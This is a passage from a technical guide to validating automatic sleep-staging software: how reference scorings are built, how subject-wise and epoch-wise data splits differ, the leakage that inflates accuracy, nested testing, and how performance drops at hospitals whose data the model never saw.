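Testing against a single scorer makes sense when a clinic wants to know how much its reports will change after it switches to software, and the right scorer for that is the clinic's own technologist. This comparison can't show whether the change is an improvement, which requires scorers from outside the clinic.

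With two scorers and adjudication, two people stage every night and a third settles the epochs on which they differ. This comes close to a majority vote of three, since a third scorer can't outvote two who agree. It takes much less work because the adjudicator stages only the disputed epochs. Two Sleep Revolution scorers differed on about 21% of epochs, or some 200 in an eight-hour night. But the disputes are mostly between N1 and its neighboring stages or between N2 and N3, so the adjudicator's judgment strongly affects the N1 and N3 totals. If the two scorers come from the same laboratory, the adjudicator won't see the epochs on which they agree only because they share a habit. The validator should also hide the software's stage from the adjudicator, who may otherwise side with it when in doubt.

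Using the majority vote of several scorers reduces the effect of individual habits, and the AASM's certification of autoscoring software also relies on a panel of technologists. But the vote underrepresents N1, because scorers seldom agree on it. Compared with the average scorer, the majority hypnogram in the table above has less N1 (33 minutes instead of 38) and eight more minutes of N2. Software that scores too little N1 therefore looks better when tested against the majority than against the individual scorers.

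Combining several scorers also requires a rule for ties. Nikkonen and colleagues had ties on 3.6% of epochs and broke them using a fixed, arbitrary order of stages. Guillot and colleagues combined four scorers, had ties on 7 to 10% of epochs, and used the stage chosen by whoever had agreed best with the others that night. An odd number of scorers reduces ties but doesn't eliminate them, since five people can split two, two and one.

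A validator can also weight the votes. Hoseini, Baseri and colleagues did this in *Personalized Scorer Modeling* (2026), using the Dreem recordings that Guillot and colleagues had published. They trained a random forest, a machine-learning method, to imitate each scorer, and gave a scorer's label more weight for stages on which the imitation worked well. They then trained and tested three types of classifier against each of three references. The most accurate type, also a random forest, had an accuracy in apnea patients of 83.7% against the best single scorer, 84.5% against the dataset's own consensus and 86.0% against the weighted consensus.

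Hoseini and colleagues take this as a sign of better labels, but that needs more evidence. The weighting gives more influence to labels that a random forest can predict from certain signal features, and the classifier behind these figures was another random forest with the same features. Its accuracy would rise even if the new labels were no closer to what a careful panel would choose. It is safer to conclude that changing the reference labels can add more than two points, as much as many papers report for a new network.

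The remaining option is to keep the scorers' disagreement. *Retrospective validation of automatic sleep analysis with grey areas model* defines the probability of a stage as the share of ten scorers who chose it. If six choose N3 and four choose N2 for an epoch, its probabilities are 0.6 for N3 and 0.4 for N2. A chart of these probabilities through the night is called a hypnodensity. Adding up the probabilities gives exactly the average time the scorers assigned to each stage, so N1 doesn't shrink as it does in a vote.

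Bakker and colleagues argue that hypnodensity should replace the hypnogram, because most epochs are ambiguous. Across their three panels, the share of epochs with full agreement followed a simple curve:

share in full agreement (%) = 98 × (number of scorers)^−0.44

This gives 72% for two scorers, 48% for five and 24% for 24. The fit is very close, but the conclusion that 70 to 80% of epochs are ambiguous depends on a strict definition of ambiguity. An epoch that 23 people call REM and one calls wake counts as ambiguous, though the single wake vote may be a mistake. That epoch should be summarised by its hypnodensity, 0.96 REM, rather than by whether the scorers were unanimous.

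Scoring by a panel takes too much time for most clinics to use as the reference. Five scorers give stage probabilities only in steps of 0.2, and ten scorers would need 200 to 400 hours for 40 nights. Software can supply stage probabilities without this extra scoring, and Somnolyzer's matched the panels' well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91 overall and 0.72 to 0.74 for N1. That match may not hold in every illness. *Hypnogram and Hypnodensity Analysis of REM Sleep Behaviour Disorder* found that two models spread their probabilities more widely in the REM sleep of people with REM sleep behaviour disorder than in that of apnea patients, but could not determine whether the sleep or the models were the cause.

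Doctors also need single numbers, such as the time of sleep onset. Bakker and colleagues propose marking sleep onset at the first epoch with a sleep probability above 0.5, which is again a majority vote.

### Leaving the scorer out of the consensus

To learn whether software scores sleep as well as a person does, the validator compares both with a panel's consensus. If the consensus includes that person's own vote, the person is partly compared with their own scoring, which is a large advantage when the panel is small.

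Scorers have an advantage over software when both are compared with a majority that includes the scorers' own votes. Suppose three people score a night, and two of them differ on 20% of epochs. If the third person always sides with one of the two, that vote decides the majority, and the third person counts as correct on all of those epochs. Software that picked between the two disputed stages at random would be correct on half of them, so its accuracy would be ten points lower even if it matched the third person everywhere else. In the Sleep Revolution study, scorers' average agreement with the majority was 86%, which includes this self-agreement, although each vote matters less among ten scorers. Pairs of the same scorers agreed on 79% of epochs.

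Bakker and colleagues avoided the problem. For each scorer in turn they built a consensus from the remaining scorers, marked that scorer against it, and marked Somnolyzer against the same consensus. They also made two other comparisons: with each remaining scorer separately, and with any of them, where a stage counted as correct if at least one other person had chosen it. The average kappas were:

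| Compared with | Panel of 6: humans / software | Panel of 9: humans / software | Panel of 12: humans / software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each other scorer | 0.62 / 0.69 | 0.62 / 0.66 | 0.60 / 0.64 |
| Consensus without the tested scorer | 0.69 / 0.78 | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.76 |
| Any other scorer | 0.90 / 0.96 | 0.95 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.99 |

Somnolyzer came out ahead in every cell, so that result doesn't depend on the choice of comparison. The size of its lead does, and so does its kappa, which was 0.64 in one comparison and 0.99 in another on the same ten nights.

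The any-scorer figure is the least useful of these as a measure of quality. It rises as the panel grows, because a dozen people will together have chosen almost every plausible stage. A program could match the most extreme scorer on every doubtful epoch, label far too much N3, and still score close to 1. Bakker and colleagues nevertheless rely on it and the consensus result to conclude that a physician can interpret the output without manual correction. Agreement on stages alone can't support that conclusion. In the Istanbul study described earlier, Somnolyzer's median AHI was higher than either human scorer's.

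### Software against five humans on the Dreem recordings

Anyone can repeat such a comparison with the Dreem collection, because the recordings and all five scorings are public. It contains 80 nights, 55 from apnea patients recorded at Stanford (DOD-O) and 25 from healthy sleepers recorded in France (DOD-H). The scorers came from three sleep centers, and each had more than five years of experience.

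Guillot and colleagues trained a small network, SimpleSleepNet, on these recordings and tested it on nights held out from training. In 2019 they announced that automated staging outperformed human scorers. Dei Rossi and colleagues have since gone further with SOMNUS, their ensemble, which had seen none of the 80 nights. These are the averages over nights:

| | Healthy: macro-F1 | Healthy: kappa | Apnea: macro-F1 | Apnea: kappa |
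|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five humans | 78.6% | 0.80 | 72.7% | 0.77 |
| Best human | 80.8% | 0.83 | 75.9% | 0.81 |
| SimpleSleepNet | 82.4% | 0.85 | 77.6% | 0.82 |
| SOMNUS | 85.2% | 0.89 | 80.2% | 0.85 |

SOMNUS outscored the best human by about four points of macro-F1 in both groups, but the size of its lead varied by stage. In the healthy sleepers it was significantly better only for wake and N2, and in the apnea patients the differences for wake and N3 were not significant.

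Dei Rossi and colleagues also scored the humans and the software against different references. They correctly compared each human with the other four, but compared the software with the four scorers who were most reliable over the whole dataset. In the healthy group this excluded expert 4, who agreed least with the rest. Expert 4's votes therefore made the reference less reliable for the other four humans but were never part of the reference for SOMNUS. The comparison would be fairer if the software's score were averaged over all five leave-one-out references, as Somnolyzer's was. Somnolyzer kept its lead under that method, so SOMNUS would probably keep some of its four-point lead, but how much is unknown.

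A majority vote cancels individual scorers' habits. A network trained on the work of many scorers also averages over such habits, which is another reason it can agree with the consensus better than any single scorer does. SOMNUS had a kappa of 0.89 with the consensus in healthy sleepers and between 0.75 and 0.82 with each of the five individual scorers. "Better than the best human" here means closer to the group's typical scoring than any one member is.

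A model has less room to outperform human scorers when they agree more closely with each other. Kaneda and colleagues tested their model against the three best of their four trained scorers, which again favors the software, and its kappa of 0.86 fell within the humans' range.

### What "human-level" can mean

A claim that software scores as well as humans is defensible only if the software agrees with human scorers at least as well as they agree with one another, on the same nights and against references built in the same way. Somnolyzer met that standard for staging on 95 nights. The claim has to name the task, since the model of Kaneda and colleagues matched human scorers on sleep stages but not on breathing events. It also has to report how well the human scorers agreed with one another, because that agreement can be low. In *Fully-automated sleep staging for Parkinson's disease and isolated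 REM sleep behavior disorder*, two human scorers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.54, no better than they agreed with the model.

Software that agrees closely with a consensus may still make harmful errors. One useful check is to look at epochs on which every human scorer agreed, because a different answer from the software on those epochs can't pass as a reasonable second opinion. Bakker and colleagues report that at least one expert shared Somnolyzer's stage on 98 to 99% of epochs. The other 1 to 2% come to between 10 and 19 epochs in an eight-hour night. These would do no harm if they were scattered through N2, but in the first 15 minutes of sleep they could create or erase the early REM period on which a narcolepsy diagnosis depends. Somnolyzer is less likely than a human scorer to pick a stage that nobody else chose, which counts in its favor, but a validator still needs to see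 where those epochs fall.

The errors may also differ in kind from human ones. Dei Rossi and colleagues compared SOMNUS with the expert scoring of 6,633 recordings from a hospital in Bern and estimated its average errors for a 50-year-old woman without apnea or leg movements. SOMNUS scored 37 more minutes of N2 than the experts, 23 fewer minutes of N3 and nine fewer minutes of sleep overall, with about five fewer stage changes per hour. For N1, the paper's text describes an excess of 26 to 29 minutes across the models, but its table shows a shortfall of that size. The table must be right, because only a shortfall is consistent with nine fewer minutes of sleep, given the errors in the other stages.

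These errors are all within the range of differences between human scorers. The Sleep Revolution scorers differed by 40 minutes on N1 and 74 minutes on N3, and part of the gap in Bern may reflect local scoring habits. However, software applies the same scoring tendencies to every patient, whereas a laboratory with four technologists mixes four sets of them.

A strong argument for the software is that it is at least consistent. In the panel of nine, kappa between pairs of humans ranged from 0.46 to 0.79, while Somnolyzer's kappa with each of them stayed between 0.62 and 0.71. People are also inconsistent with themselves. Bakker and colleagues describe an earlier study in which two technologists staged 56 nights, edited their own work months later and then edited a computer's scoring. The six versions agreed on only 66% of epochs, mostly because the rest could reasonably be scored more than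 one way. For a patient recorded before and after treatment, or for a drug trial with 20 hospitals, a scorer with a fixed bias may well be preferable to several accurate scorers who disagree.

A fixed bias in the software is also easier to measure and allow for than drift in a technologist's scoring. But someone has to measure it on patients like the clinic's own, and the measurement is valid only until the vendor changes the model or the clinic changes its equipment. Consistency doesn't help a patient near a cut-off if the software makes the same mistake each time it scores the night.

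## Splitting the data by patient

A clinic needs software that can score people it hasn't recorded yet, so a fair test uses people whose data played no part in building the model, which many published tests fail to do. The easiest way to divide a sleep dataset is to shuffle all the epochs and set some aside, but this puts parts of the same night in both the training set and the test set. The resulting score measures how well the model scores the remaining epochs of nights it was partly trained on.

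### Why an epoch-wise split flatters a model

Sleep stages usually last minutes, so neighboring epochs tend to have similar signals and the same label. If a developer shuffles a night and tests on a random 15% of its epochs, about 98% of the test epochs will have at least one immediate neighbor in the training set (1 − 0.15² = 0.98). A model could do well by finding the most similar training epoch and copying its label. Networks that read epochs in sequence have a further advantage, because a network that reads runs of 35 epochs, the length Dei Rossi and colleagues used, would receive many test epochs during training as context for their neighbors.

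A person's EEG is also recognizable. In *Disentangling EEG Fingerprinting and Sleep Biomarkers Using Generalized Weighted Ordinal Patterns*, Duarte and colleagues (2026) used a single EEG channel from one night for each of 31 healthy adults in Sleep-EDF. They described each epoch with 3,150 numbers that capture how often the signal rises and falls in particular patterns and how large the swings are. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, identified the sleeper from one epoch 63.9% of the time, compared with 3.2% for guessing.

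The training and test epochs came from the same night, so the model may have partly recognized that night's electrode placement rather than the person's brain activity. This distinction hardly matters for a test of sleep staging, because a model could use either one under an epoch-wise split, and neither helps with a new patient.

### How much staging accuracy falls on new people

Duarte and colleagues used the same 3,150 features to measure how much staging performance drops on new people. In each of 24 rounds, they held out four randomly chosen people and trained a staging model on 85% of the epochs from the other 27. They then tested the model on the remaining 15% of those epochs and on the four held-out people. Average accuracy was 79.2% on the people used in training and 75.8% on the held-out people. Kappa fell by 0.061 and macro-F1 by 0.084.

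These differences are hard to interpret because the two test sets had different mixes of stages. The familiar set contained about equal numbers of each stage, while the unfamiliar set had the natural mix. N1 is rare in the natural mix, so a modest number of false N1 labels lowers its F1 sharply, which probably explains part of the 0.084 difference. The natural mix has the opposite effect on accuracy, raising it because there are fewer of the N1 epochs that models find hard. Balanced accuracy, the share of each stage's epochs that the model identifies correctly, averaged across stages, depends much less on the mix. It fell by 4.8 points, which is probably the best estimate of the loss in performance in this study.

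Duarte and colleagues also argue that their staging model hardly used identity, because the feature importance rankings were almost the same for familiar and new people (rank correlation 0.998). This is weak evidence, since the same trained model produced both rankings and they were bound to be similar. It is more informative that the top features for staging and for identifying the sleeper barely overlapped, and that the accuracy loss was small.

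*Cross-Validation and Normalization in EEG Sleep Staging* (2026) reports larger losses. When the data were split by person instead of by epoch, the median macro-F1 fell from 0.70 to about 0.61 on Sleep-EDF and from 0.71 to about 0.64 on ISRUC, another public sleep dataset. The paper calls the epoch-wise split "record-wise", which some readers will take to mean that whole recordings stayed together, so it is worth checking how any paper uses the term.

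A loss of seven to nine points is modest, but it is two to three times the three-point improvement that many papers report for a new network. A weaker model tested on an epoch-wise split can therefore score higher than a stronger model tested on held-out subjects. Readers cannot correct the inflated score by subtracting a standard amount, because the inflation depends on the dataset and probably on the model, with larger networks better able to memorize individuals.

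### Why disease classifiers lose far more

The same mistake does much more damage in studies that use EEG to detect a disease. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) reviewed 63 papers that applied deep learning to conditions such as Alzheimer's disease, depression and epilepsy. Only 17 clearly kept each person's data on one side of the split. Another 39 appeared to split by segment (a short piece of a recording), three used both methods, and four were unclear. The reviewers counted a paper as splitting by segment if it cut up recordings and didn't mention keeping people separate, so a few of the 39 may have kept them separate without reporting it.

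They then measured the effect by rerunning a published network on 49 people with Alzheimer's disease and 49 with memory complaints but no measurable impairment. Accuracy was 99.8% with shuffled two-second segments and 53.0% on new people, no better than guessing. Aggul (2026), in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, found the same pattern with a random forest. Balanced accuracy fell from 95.6% to 61.0% for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder in 121 children, and from 92.0% to 56.2% for Parkinson's disease in 149 adults.

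The losses are so large because each person in these studies has only one label, so a model that can identify the person can give the right label. Suppose half of the 31 sleepers had a disease, and a model could only identify the sleeper, with 63.9% accuracy. It would give the right diagnosis for those epochs and for about half of the rest, or 82% in total, without having learned anything about the disease. Identifying the person helps much less in sleep staging, because everyone contributes epochs of every stage. At most, the model would learn that a sleeper has a lot of N3, or what their N2 looks like.

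Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, provide a good test of this explanation because they ran the same four networks on both kinds of task. With shuffled segments, three of the four came close to 100% balanced accuracy in classifying Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease. On new people, the median for Parkinson's ranged from 53.3% to 85.4% depending on the network. In the third task, telling left from right fist movements, real or imagined, each person supplied every label. Shuffling inflated those scores too, but much less.

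Seizure detection falls in between. Brookshire and colleagues found that accuracy dropped from 79.1% with shuffled segments to 65.1% on new patients. Each patient had segments with and without seizures, so a model couldn't label a segment just by recognizing the patient. But there were only 14 patients and 47 seizures, and shuffling put pieces of the same seizure in both the training and test sets.

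Software that only assigns sleep stages is like the fist-movement task, because the label varies within each person. Software that also estimates whether a patient has narcolepsy or REM sleep behavior disorder gives one label per person, and a validator should expect a test of that feature to be worthless if the data are split by epoch.

### Leaks that survive a split by person

Developers may report splitting by subject and still let information from the test people reach the model. The simplest case is a person with more than one recording. The main part of Sleep-EDF has 153 nights from only 78 people. If a developer holds out a random tenth of the nights, nearly nine in ten of the test nights will come from someone whose other night is in the training set. The Sleep Heart Health Study has the same problem on a larger scale, with 8,444 recordings from 5,797 people. Relatives may matter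 too, because EEG patterns are partly inherited. In a study of 144 families with sleep apnea, Dei Rossi and colleagues sensibly kept each family on one side of the split.

Overlap with pretraining data is harder to spot. Many teams now fine-tune a published model. The published U-Sleep model was trained on several public collections, including part of Sleep-EDF. A team that fine-tunes it on its own patients and then tests it on randomly chosen Sleep-EDF nights will be testing partly on people from the original training set, even if it has split its own patients correctly. To avoid this, the team needs a list of the people in that training set, not just the names of the datasets. Buyers of commercial software know less about the training data, which could include any public recording. A clinic's own recordings are usually the safest test data, unless the clinic has supplied data to the maker.

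Normalization can also leak information from the test set. Developers rescale the signals before training, typically by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If they calculate those two figures from the whole dataset, the test people's data influences the model's input. The effect is probably small in a large dataset, but developers can easily avoid it by calculating the figures from the training people alone, which *Cross-Validation and Normalization in EEG Sleep Staging* calls fold-aware normalization. They can also use subject-aware normalization, as Aggul did, which rescales each recording by its own mean and spread. This uses the test person's signal but not their labels, and a clinic has the whole recording by morning, so the test is still fair.

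*Cross-Validation and Normalization in EEG Sleep Staging* found that fold-aware normalization did better in standard tests, but subject-aware normalization gave the most consistent results when combined with adapting the model to each new recording without labels. On ISRUC, subject-aware normalization gave a macro-F1 0.08 higher and a kappa 0.10 higher than fold-aware normalization. The choice of normalization thus mattered about as much as the choice of split, so a test result applies only to software that normalizes recordings the way the tested version did.

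The last common leak comes from using the test group to decide when to stop training. A network that trains for too long starts to memorize its training data, so developers track its performance on a separate group of people and keep the version that does best there. With a small dataset, developers may be tempted to use the test group for this. The score they report then comes from the version that happened to suit those particular people best. Choosing between networks or settings by their test scores has the same effect.

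### Nested leave-subjects-out testing

Nested testing prevents the last of these leaks by keeping the people who guide the training apart from the people who supply the score. It suits datasets of a few dozen people, where a single test group would be too small to trust. With 50 patients, the version that Del Pup and colleagues describe would work like this:

1. Divide the patients at random into ten groups of five, keeping all of a person's recordings together.
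2. Set one group aside as the test group.
3. Divide the other 45 patients into ten smaller groups of four or five.
4. Train a model on nine of the smaller groups. Calculate any shared normalization figures from those nine only, and use the tenth to choose the settings and decide when to stop.
5. Score the five test patients with that model.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until each of the smaller groups has guided the training once. This gives ten models, and so ten scores for each test patient.
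7. Return to step 2 with the next test group, until every patient has been in a test group.

The whole procedure trains 100 models. A more extreme version holds out one patient for testing and another for deciding when to stop training, which requires 50 × 49 = 2,450 models for 50 patients.

Del Pup and colleagues trained over 100,000 models to compare nested testing with ordinary held-out-subject testing, which uses the test group to decide when to stop training. Across ten test groups in each of three tasks, the nested score was higher in only four to nine of the 30 comparisons for each network, so ordinary testing usually inflated the result. It could also change which network looked best. When they held out one person at a time, DeepConvNet, a fairly large network, led on the disease tasks, with a median balanced accuracy of 100% for Parkinson's and 90.6% for Alzheimer's. Under nested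 testing, the smallest network did best.

In their experiments, the largest network's Parkinson's score on the same test group could also vary by more than 40 points, depending on which smaller group of people guided the training. These were disease and movement tasks, and the effect on sleep staging is probably smaller because each person contributes hundreds of epochs from all five stages. Even so, the results of a paper that tests a large network on 20 sleepers and uses the test group to decide when to stop training should not be taken at face value.

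Nested testing evaluates a way of building models, and the 100 models are usually discarded. The developer then trains a final model on all the patients, and that model is untested until it scores new ones. A clinic evaluating a finished product needs no folds if the software is fixed and the maker has never had the clinic's recordings, because every patient is then a test patient. If the clinic uses the results to adjust a setting, such as the threshold for scoring an arousal, it needs new patients to test the adjusted version.

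### Trimming the daytime wake

Daytime wake epochs can inflate accuracy even when no patient is in both the training and test sets. A model that correctly scores 80% of 1,000 in-bed epochs and 99% of 1,000 daytime wake epochs has an overall accuracy of 89.5%.

Extra wake was the suspected reason why SOMNUS beat SleepTransformer on accuracy on Sleep-EDF (0.92 to 0.85) despite its lower macro-F1 (0.75 to 0.79). The published scores make it possible to check whether SOMNUS's recordings included the daytime. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the agreement expected by chance:

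p_e = 1 − (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 − κ)

For SleepTransformer, with a kappa of 0.79, chance agreement is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.21 = 0.29, a normal value for a night's sleep. For SOMNUS, with a kappa of 0.84, it is 1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.16 = 0.50, which requires one stage to fill about two thirds of the epochs. The untrimmed recordings last almost 23 hours, so someone who sleeps for seven of them is awake for about 69% of the time, and wake alone adds 0.69 × 0.69 ≈ 0.48 to chance agreement. SOMNUS's score therefore almost certainly includes the daytime. The F1 for wake also suggests this, since it was 98.4% on these recordings but 79.3% on the smaller part of Sleep-EDF, which comes from a separate study.

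We can also estimate SOMNUS's accuracy on the night itself. If a trimmed recording lasts nine hours and SOMNUS classified 99% of the wake outside it correctly, its accuracy on the trimmed recording would be about 0.81. Assuming eight or ten hours instead gives 0.79 or 0.83. All three estimates are below SleepTransformer's 0.85, so with the same trimming SOMNUS would probably have scored lower on accuracy too.

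Trimming can't explain the lower macro-F1, which is probably due to the training data. U-Sleep also scored 0.79 and, like SleepTransformer, had been trained on part of Sleep-EDF.

Trimming too much of a recording can hide important errors. Duarte and colleagues kept only the 30 minutes before the first sleep epoch and the 30 minutes after the last, which is reasonable for healthy young adults. But if a patient with insomnia lies awake for 90 minutes, this trimming removes the first hour of the recording, and software is likely to mistake quiet wakefulness in bed for sleep. A clinic should test on the period from lights off to lights on, because it calculates the sleep time and sleep latency in its reports from that period.

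### Patients, not epochs, set the precision

A test on 50 patients with 900 epochs each has 45,000 epochs. If each epoch were an independent trial, an accuracy of 85% would have a 95% confidence interval of only 0.3 points on either side. But the epochs aren't independent. A patient with unusual brain waves or a loose electrode will have many wrong epochs, and an easy patient will have few. The standard correction for clustered data is

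effective sample size = N × m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where N is the number of patients, m is the number of epochs per patient, and ρ is the within-patient correlation, which measures how much more alike two results are when they come from the same patient. With an illustrative ρ of 0.05, the 45,000 epochs are worth 45,000 ÷ (1 + 899 × 0.05) = 980 independent ones. The interval grows to 2.2 points on either side.

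| Patients | Epochs per patient | Total epochs | Effective epochs | 95% interval around 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 900 | 18,000 | 392 | ±3.5 points |
| 50 | 900 | 45,000 | 980 | ±2.2 points |
| 50 | 1,800 | 90,000 | 990 | ±2.2 points |
| 100 | 900 | 90,000 | 1,960 | ±1.6 points |

Doubling the number of patients doubles the effective sample, but doubling the length of the recordings adds almost nothing, because the effective sample cannot exceed N ÷ ρ, which is 1,000 for 50 patients. A second night from each patient would help slightly more than the table suggests, because two nights differ more than two halves of one night, but scoring new patients is still a much better use of a technologist's time.

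At an average accuracy of 85%, even a correlation of 0.05 means that the accuracies of individual patients have a standard deviation of about 8 points (the square root of 0.05 × 0.85 × 0.15). This is realistic, since the standard deviation of SOMNUS's macro-F1 across nights was between 4 and 11 points, depending on the dataset. A simpler way to get the same interval is to divide the standard deviation of the patients' accuracies by the square root of the number of patients and multiply by 1.96. Here that gives ±2.2 points (1.96 × 8 ÷ √50).

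Macro-F1 and kappa for a whole test set have no such simple formula, so validators use a bootstrap. They draw 50 patients at random from the 50, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score from all the epochs of the patients they drew. They repeat this about 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. They must draw patients, because drawing epochs would produce the interval of 0.3 points again.

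In Aggul's study, 121 children supplied 15,014 two-second windows, but the best network's balanced accuracy of 0.73 still had a wide interval, from 0.66 to 0.80. Aggul concludes that precision depended on the number of participants rather than the number of windows. In a sleep study with 20 patients, a one-point difference in accuracy between two networks is within the noise unless both networks scored the same patients and the advantage holds for most of them.

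### Reading an unusually tight result

A result can be surprisingly good even when the split is sound. *Automated EEG-based sleep staging in REM sleep behavior disorder using MSIF-Net* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that uses only EEG to sort epochs into wake, REM and non-REM sleep. In 44 patients, its estimate of REM as a percentage of total sleep time differed from the manual figure by an average of −0.23 percentage points, with limits of agreement from −1.78 to 1.32 and an intraclass correlation of 0.994. Software usually struggles to recognize REM in this disorder, so the first thing to check is whether the model was trained on data from these patients.

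According to their methods, Li and colleagues first trained and tested the model on 17 patients in five folds, keeping all of a patient's epochs in the same fold. They decided when to stop training using a separate group of patients from the training folds, not the test fold. They then retrained the model on all 17 patients, froze it and applied it to 44 other patients. Both groups came from the same hospital, so this was a held-out-subject test and not an external one, but there is no sign of a leak between patients.

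The result doesn't fit well with the model's error rates. In the 17 patients, the model correctly labelled 81% of the REM epochs, and 79% of the epochs it labelled REM were REM. A typical patient among the 44 slept for 335 minutes, or 670 epochs, of which about 85 were REM. At the same error rates, the model would miss 16 of the 85 and wrongly label 18 others as REM. These errors nearly cancel, which explains the small average difference. But for the limits of agreement to hold, they must cancel to within about ten epochs in almost every patient.

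That could happen if the errors were scattered at random and the model worked equally well on everyone. Neither is likely, because scoring errors tend to come in runs and patients with this disorder differ a great deal. Li and colleagues cite an earlier system that detected 45% of REM epochs on average, with a standard deviation of 30 points between patients. If Li and colleagues' model detected 65% of one patient's REM instead of 81%, with the same number of false labels, its REM figure would be about 1.8 points too low, which is already at the edge of the limits.

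The agreement is also closer than human scorers usually achieve. Across the same 50 nights, the ten Sleep Revolution scorers' average REM times ranged from 78 to 98 minutes, a gap of nearly five percentage points of sleep time. In the Chinese study, two technologists scored the recordings and a third settled their differences, which makes the reference more consistent, but probably not enough to explain limits this narrow.

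Li and colleagues also report equally good agreement for non-REM sleep, but the REM and non-REM percentages add up to 100, so this result adds no new evidence. Because both are shares of total sleep time, both can be accurate even when the software gets the amount of sleep wrong. Li and colleagues decided against comparing individual epochs in the 44 patients, partly because epochs from the same person are strongly correlated. That is a good reason to calculate the scores separately for each patient, but not to leave them out. The share of REM epochs the model found in each patient, along with the number of epochs it wrongly labelled REM, would show whether the model is this consistent or whether its errors cancelled out.

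## Testing at hospitals the model has not seen

A held-out-subject test uses new patients, but their recordings come from the same amplifiers and electrode positions as the training recordings, and the same few technologists scored both sets. A clinic that buys the software has its own equipment and technologists. Estimating how well the software will work there requires an external test, which uses recordings from a hospital that supplied no training data.

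### What differs between hospitals

Public sleep collections show how much recordings vary. These are five of the 24 that Dei Rossi and colleagues used:

| Collection | EEG positions | Samples per second | Scoring rules | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep Heart Health Study | Center only | 125 (EOG 50) | 1968 manual, converted | Over 40, mostly with apnea or another breathing disorder |
| MESA, a US heart study | Two pairs along the midline, one at the center | 256 | AASM | Average age 69 |
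| Sleep-EDF, main part | Two pairs along the midline | 100 | 1968 manual, converted | Healthy, aged 25 to 101 |
| DOD-O | Forehead, front and center, some paired with the back | 250, then filtered to 0.4–18 Hz | AASM | Apnea patients |
| Bern registry | Front, center and back | 200 | AASM | Patients with all kinds of sleep disorder, aged 0 to 91 |

Electrode position changes how a sleep stage looks in the recording. Alpha waves are strongest at the back of the head, and the slow waves of N3 are strongest at the front. Two midline electrodes a few centimeters apart both pick up most slow waves, so these waves look smaller in a channel that records the difference between the two. The same deep sleep can therefore exceed the 75-microvolt threshold for slow waves at one hospital but not at another that uses different electrodes.

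Amplifiers and filters limit which frequencies the software receives. A channel sampled 50 times a second holds nothing above 25 Hz, and resampling it to a higher rate doesn't restore those frequencies. Mains electricity adds interference at 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America.

Scoring habits also seem to vary by hospital. In the Sleep Revolution study, the pairs of scorers who agreed most closely worked at the same center. Patient mix varies most visibly, with average age ranging from 7 to 83 across the collections that Dei Rossi and colleagues used for training.

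### Why a local test misses the problem

Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman (2021), in *Inter-database validation of a deep learning approach for automatic sleep scoring*, used six public datasets to measure how much performance drops on data from other sources. They trained a separate network on each dataset, tested it on a held-out fifth of that dataset, and then ran it on the other five. Their best design had an average kappa of 0.80 on the held-out data and 0.54 on the other datasets.

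They also tried an optional cleaning step that removes mains interference, slow drift in the chin signal and traces of the heartbeat. On recordings from 25 patients in Dublin, the locally trained network had a kappa of 0.79 both with and without this step. Networks trained on the other datasets scored between 0.39 and 0.58 on the Dublin patients without the step, and between 0.01 and 0.22 with it. The local test did not reveal this problem because the cleaning affected its training and test data in the same way.

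The drop from 0.80 to 0.54 probably overstates how much worse the networks do at a new hospital. Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman describe setting aside 20% of the data for testing, and a further share for deciding when to stop training, but they don't mention keeping each patient's epochs together. The kappas on these two sets were within 0.02 of each other for every network on every dataset, including one with only 20 people. Two groups of three or four different patients would rarely match that closely. The data were therefore probably split by epoch rather than by patient, which would have inflated the 0.80. The 0.54 isn't inflated in this way, because none of those patients were in the training data.

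Testing on a thousand patients from one hospital narrows the confidence interval around the model's score there, but it doesn't show how well the model will score at other hospitals.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Leave-one-dataset-out testing holds out whole datasets, just as a held-out-subject test holds out people. With eight datasets, the developer trains a model on seven, tests it on the eighth, and repeats this until every dataset has been the test set once.

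Some datasets are harder than others, so each external score needs something to compare it with. Guillot and Thorey (2021), in *RobustSleepNet*, compared it with the score of the same network trained on the held-out dataset itself, using folds split by patient. They also fine-tuned the externally trained network on part of the held-out dataset and tested it on the rest. These are their macro-F1 scores, pooled over all epochs:

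| Held-out dataset | Nights | Trained on the other seven | Trained on this dataset | Trained on the other seven, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOD-H | 25 | 84.4 | 81.6 | 85.1 |
| DOD-O | 55 | 79.2 | 80.5 | 82.7 |
| CAP | 106 | 64.9 | 71.8 | 73.8 |
| MASS | 115 | 78.7 | 81.1 | 82.5 |
| Sleep-EDF | 197 | 75.2 | 77.8 | 79.6 |
| MrOS | 586 | 72.6 | 74.1 | 75.6 |
| MESA | 2,053 | 74.9 | 79.2 | 79.5 |
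| Sleep Heart Health Study | 2,651 | 76.3 | 79.2 | 80.0 |

On average, the externally trained network reached 97% of the local network's score. This somewhat overstates its performance, because the local network had only about 20 nights to learn from on DOD-H and 44 on DOD-O. The external network was three to four points behind on the two largest datasets, where the local network had plenty of data, and seven points behind on CAP. CAP comes from a single center that scored by the 1968 manual, and most of its patients have disorders that are rare in the other seven datasets, such as frontal lobe epilepsy during sleep. Any of these could explain the seven-point gap.

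Guillot and Thorey also trained the network on one dataset at a time. After training on DOD-H, which contains only healthy volunteers, it reached 65% of the local score on MrOS, a study of men with an average age of 81. After training on MrOS, it reached 93% of the local score on DOD-H. Their earlier network, SimpleSleepNet, also transferred better to healthy sleepers than from them. Its kappa fell from 0.85 to 0.46 when it was trained on healthy sleepers and tested on apnea patients, but only from 0.82 to 0.78 in the opposite direction. An external test on healthy volunteers is therefore easy, and a buyer should give it little weight.

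Fine-tuning beat local training on all eight datasets, but it took 10 to 40 scored nights to match the local network on most of them. On three datasets, fine-tuning on the first few nights made the pretrained network worse.

### Electrodes in unusual places

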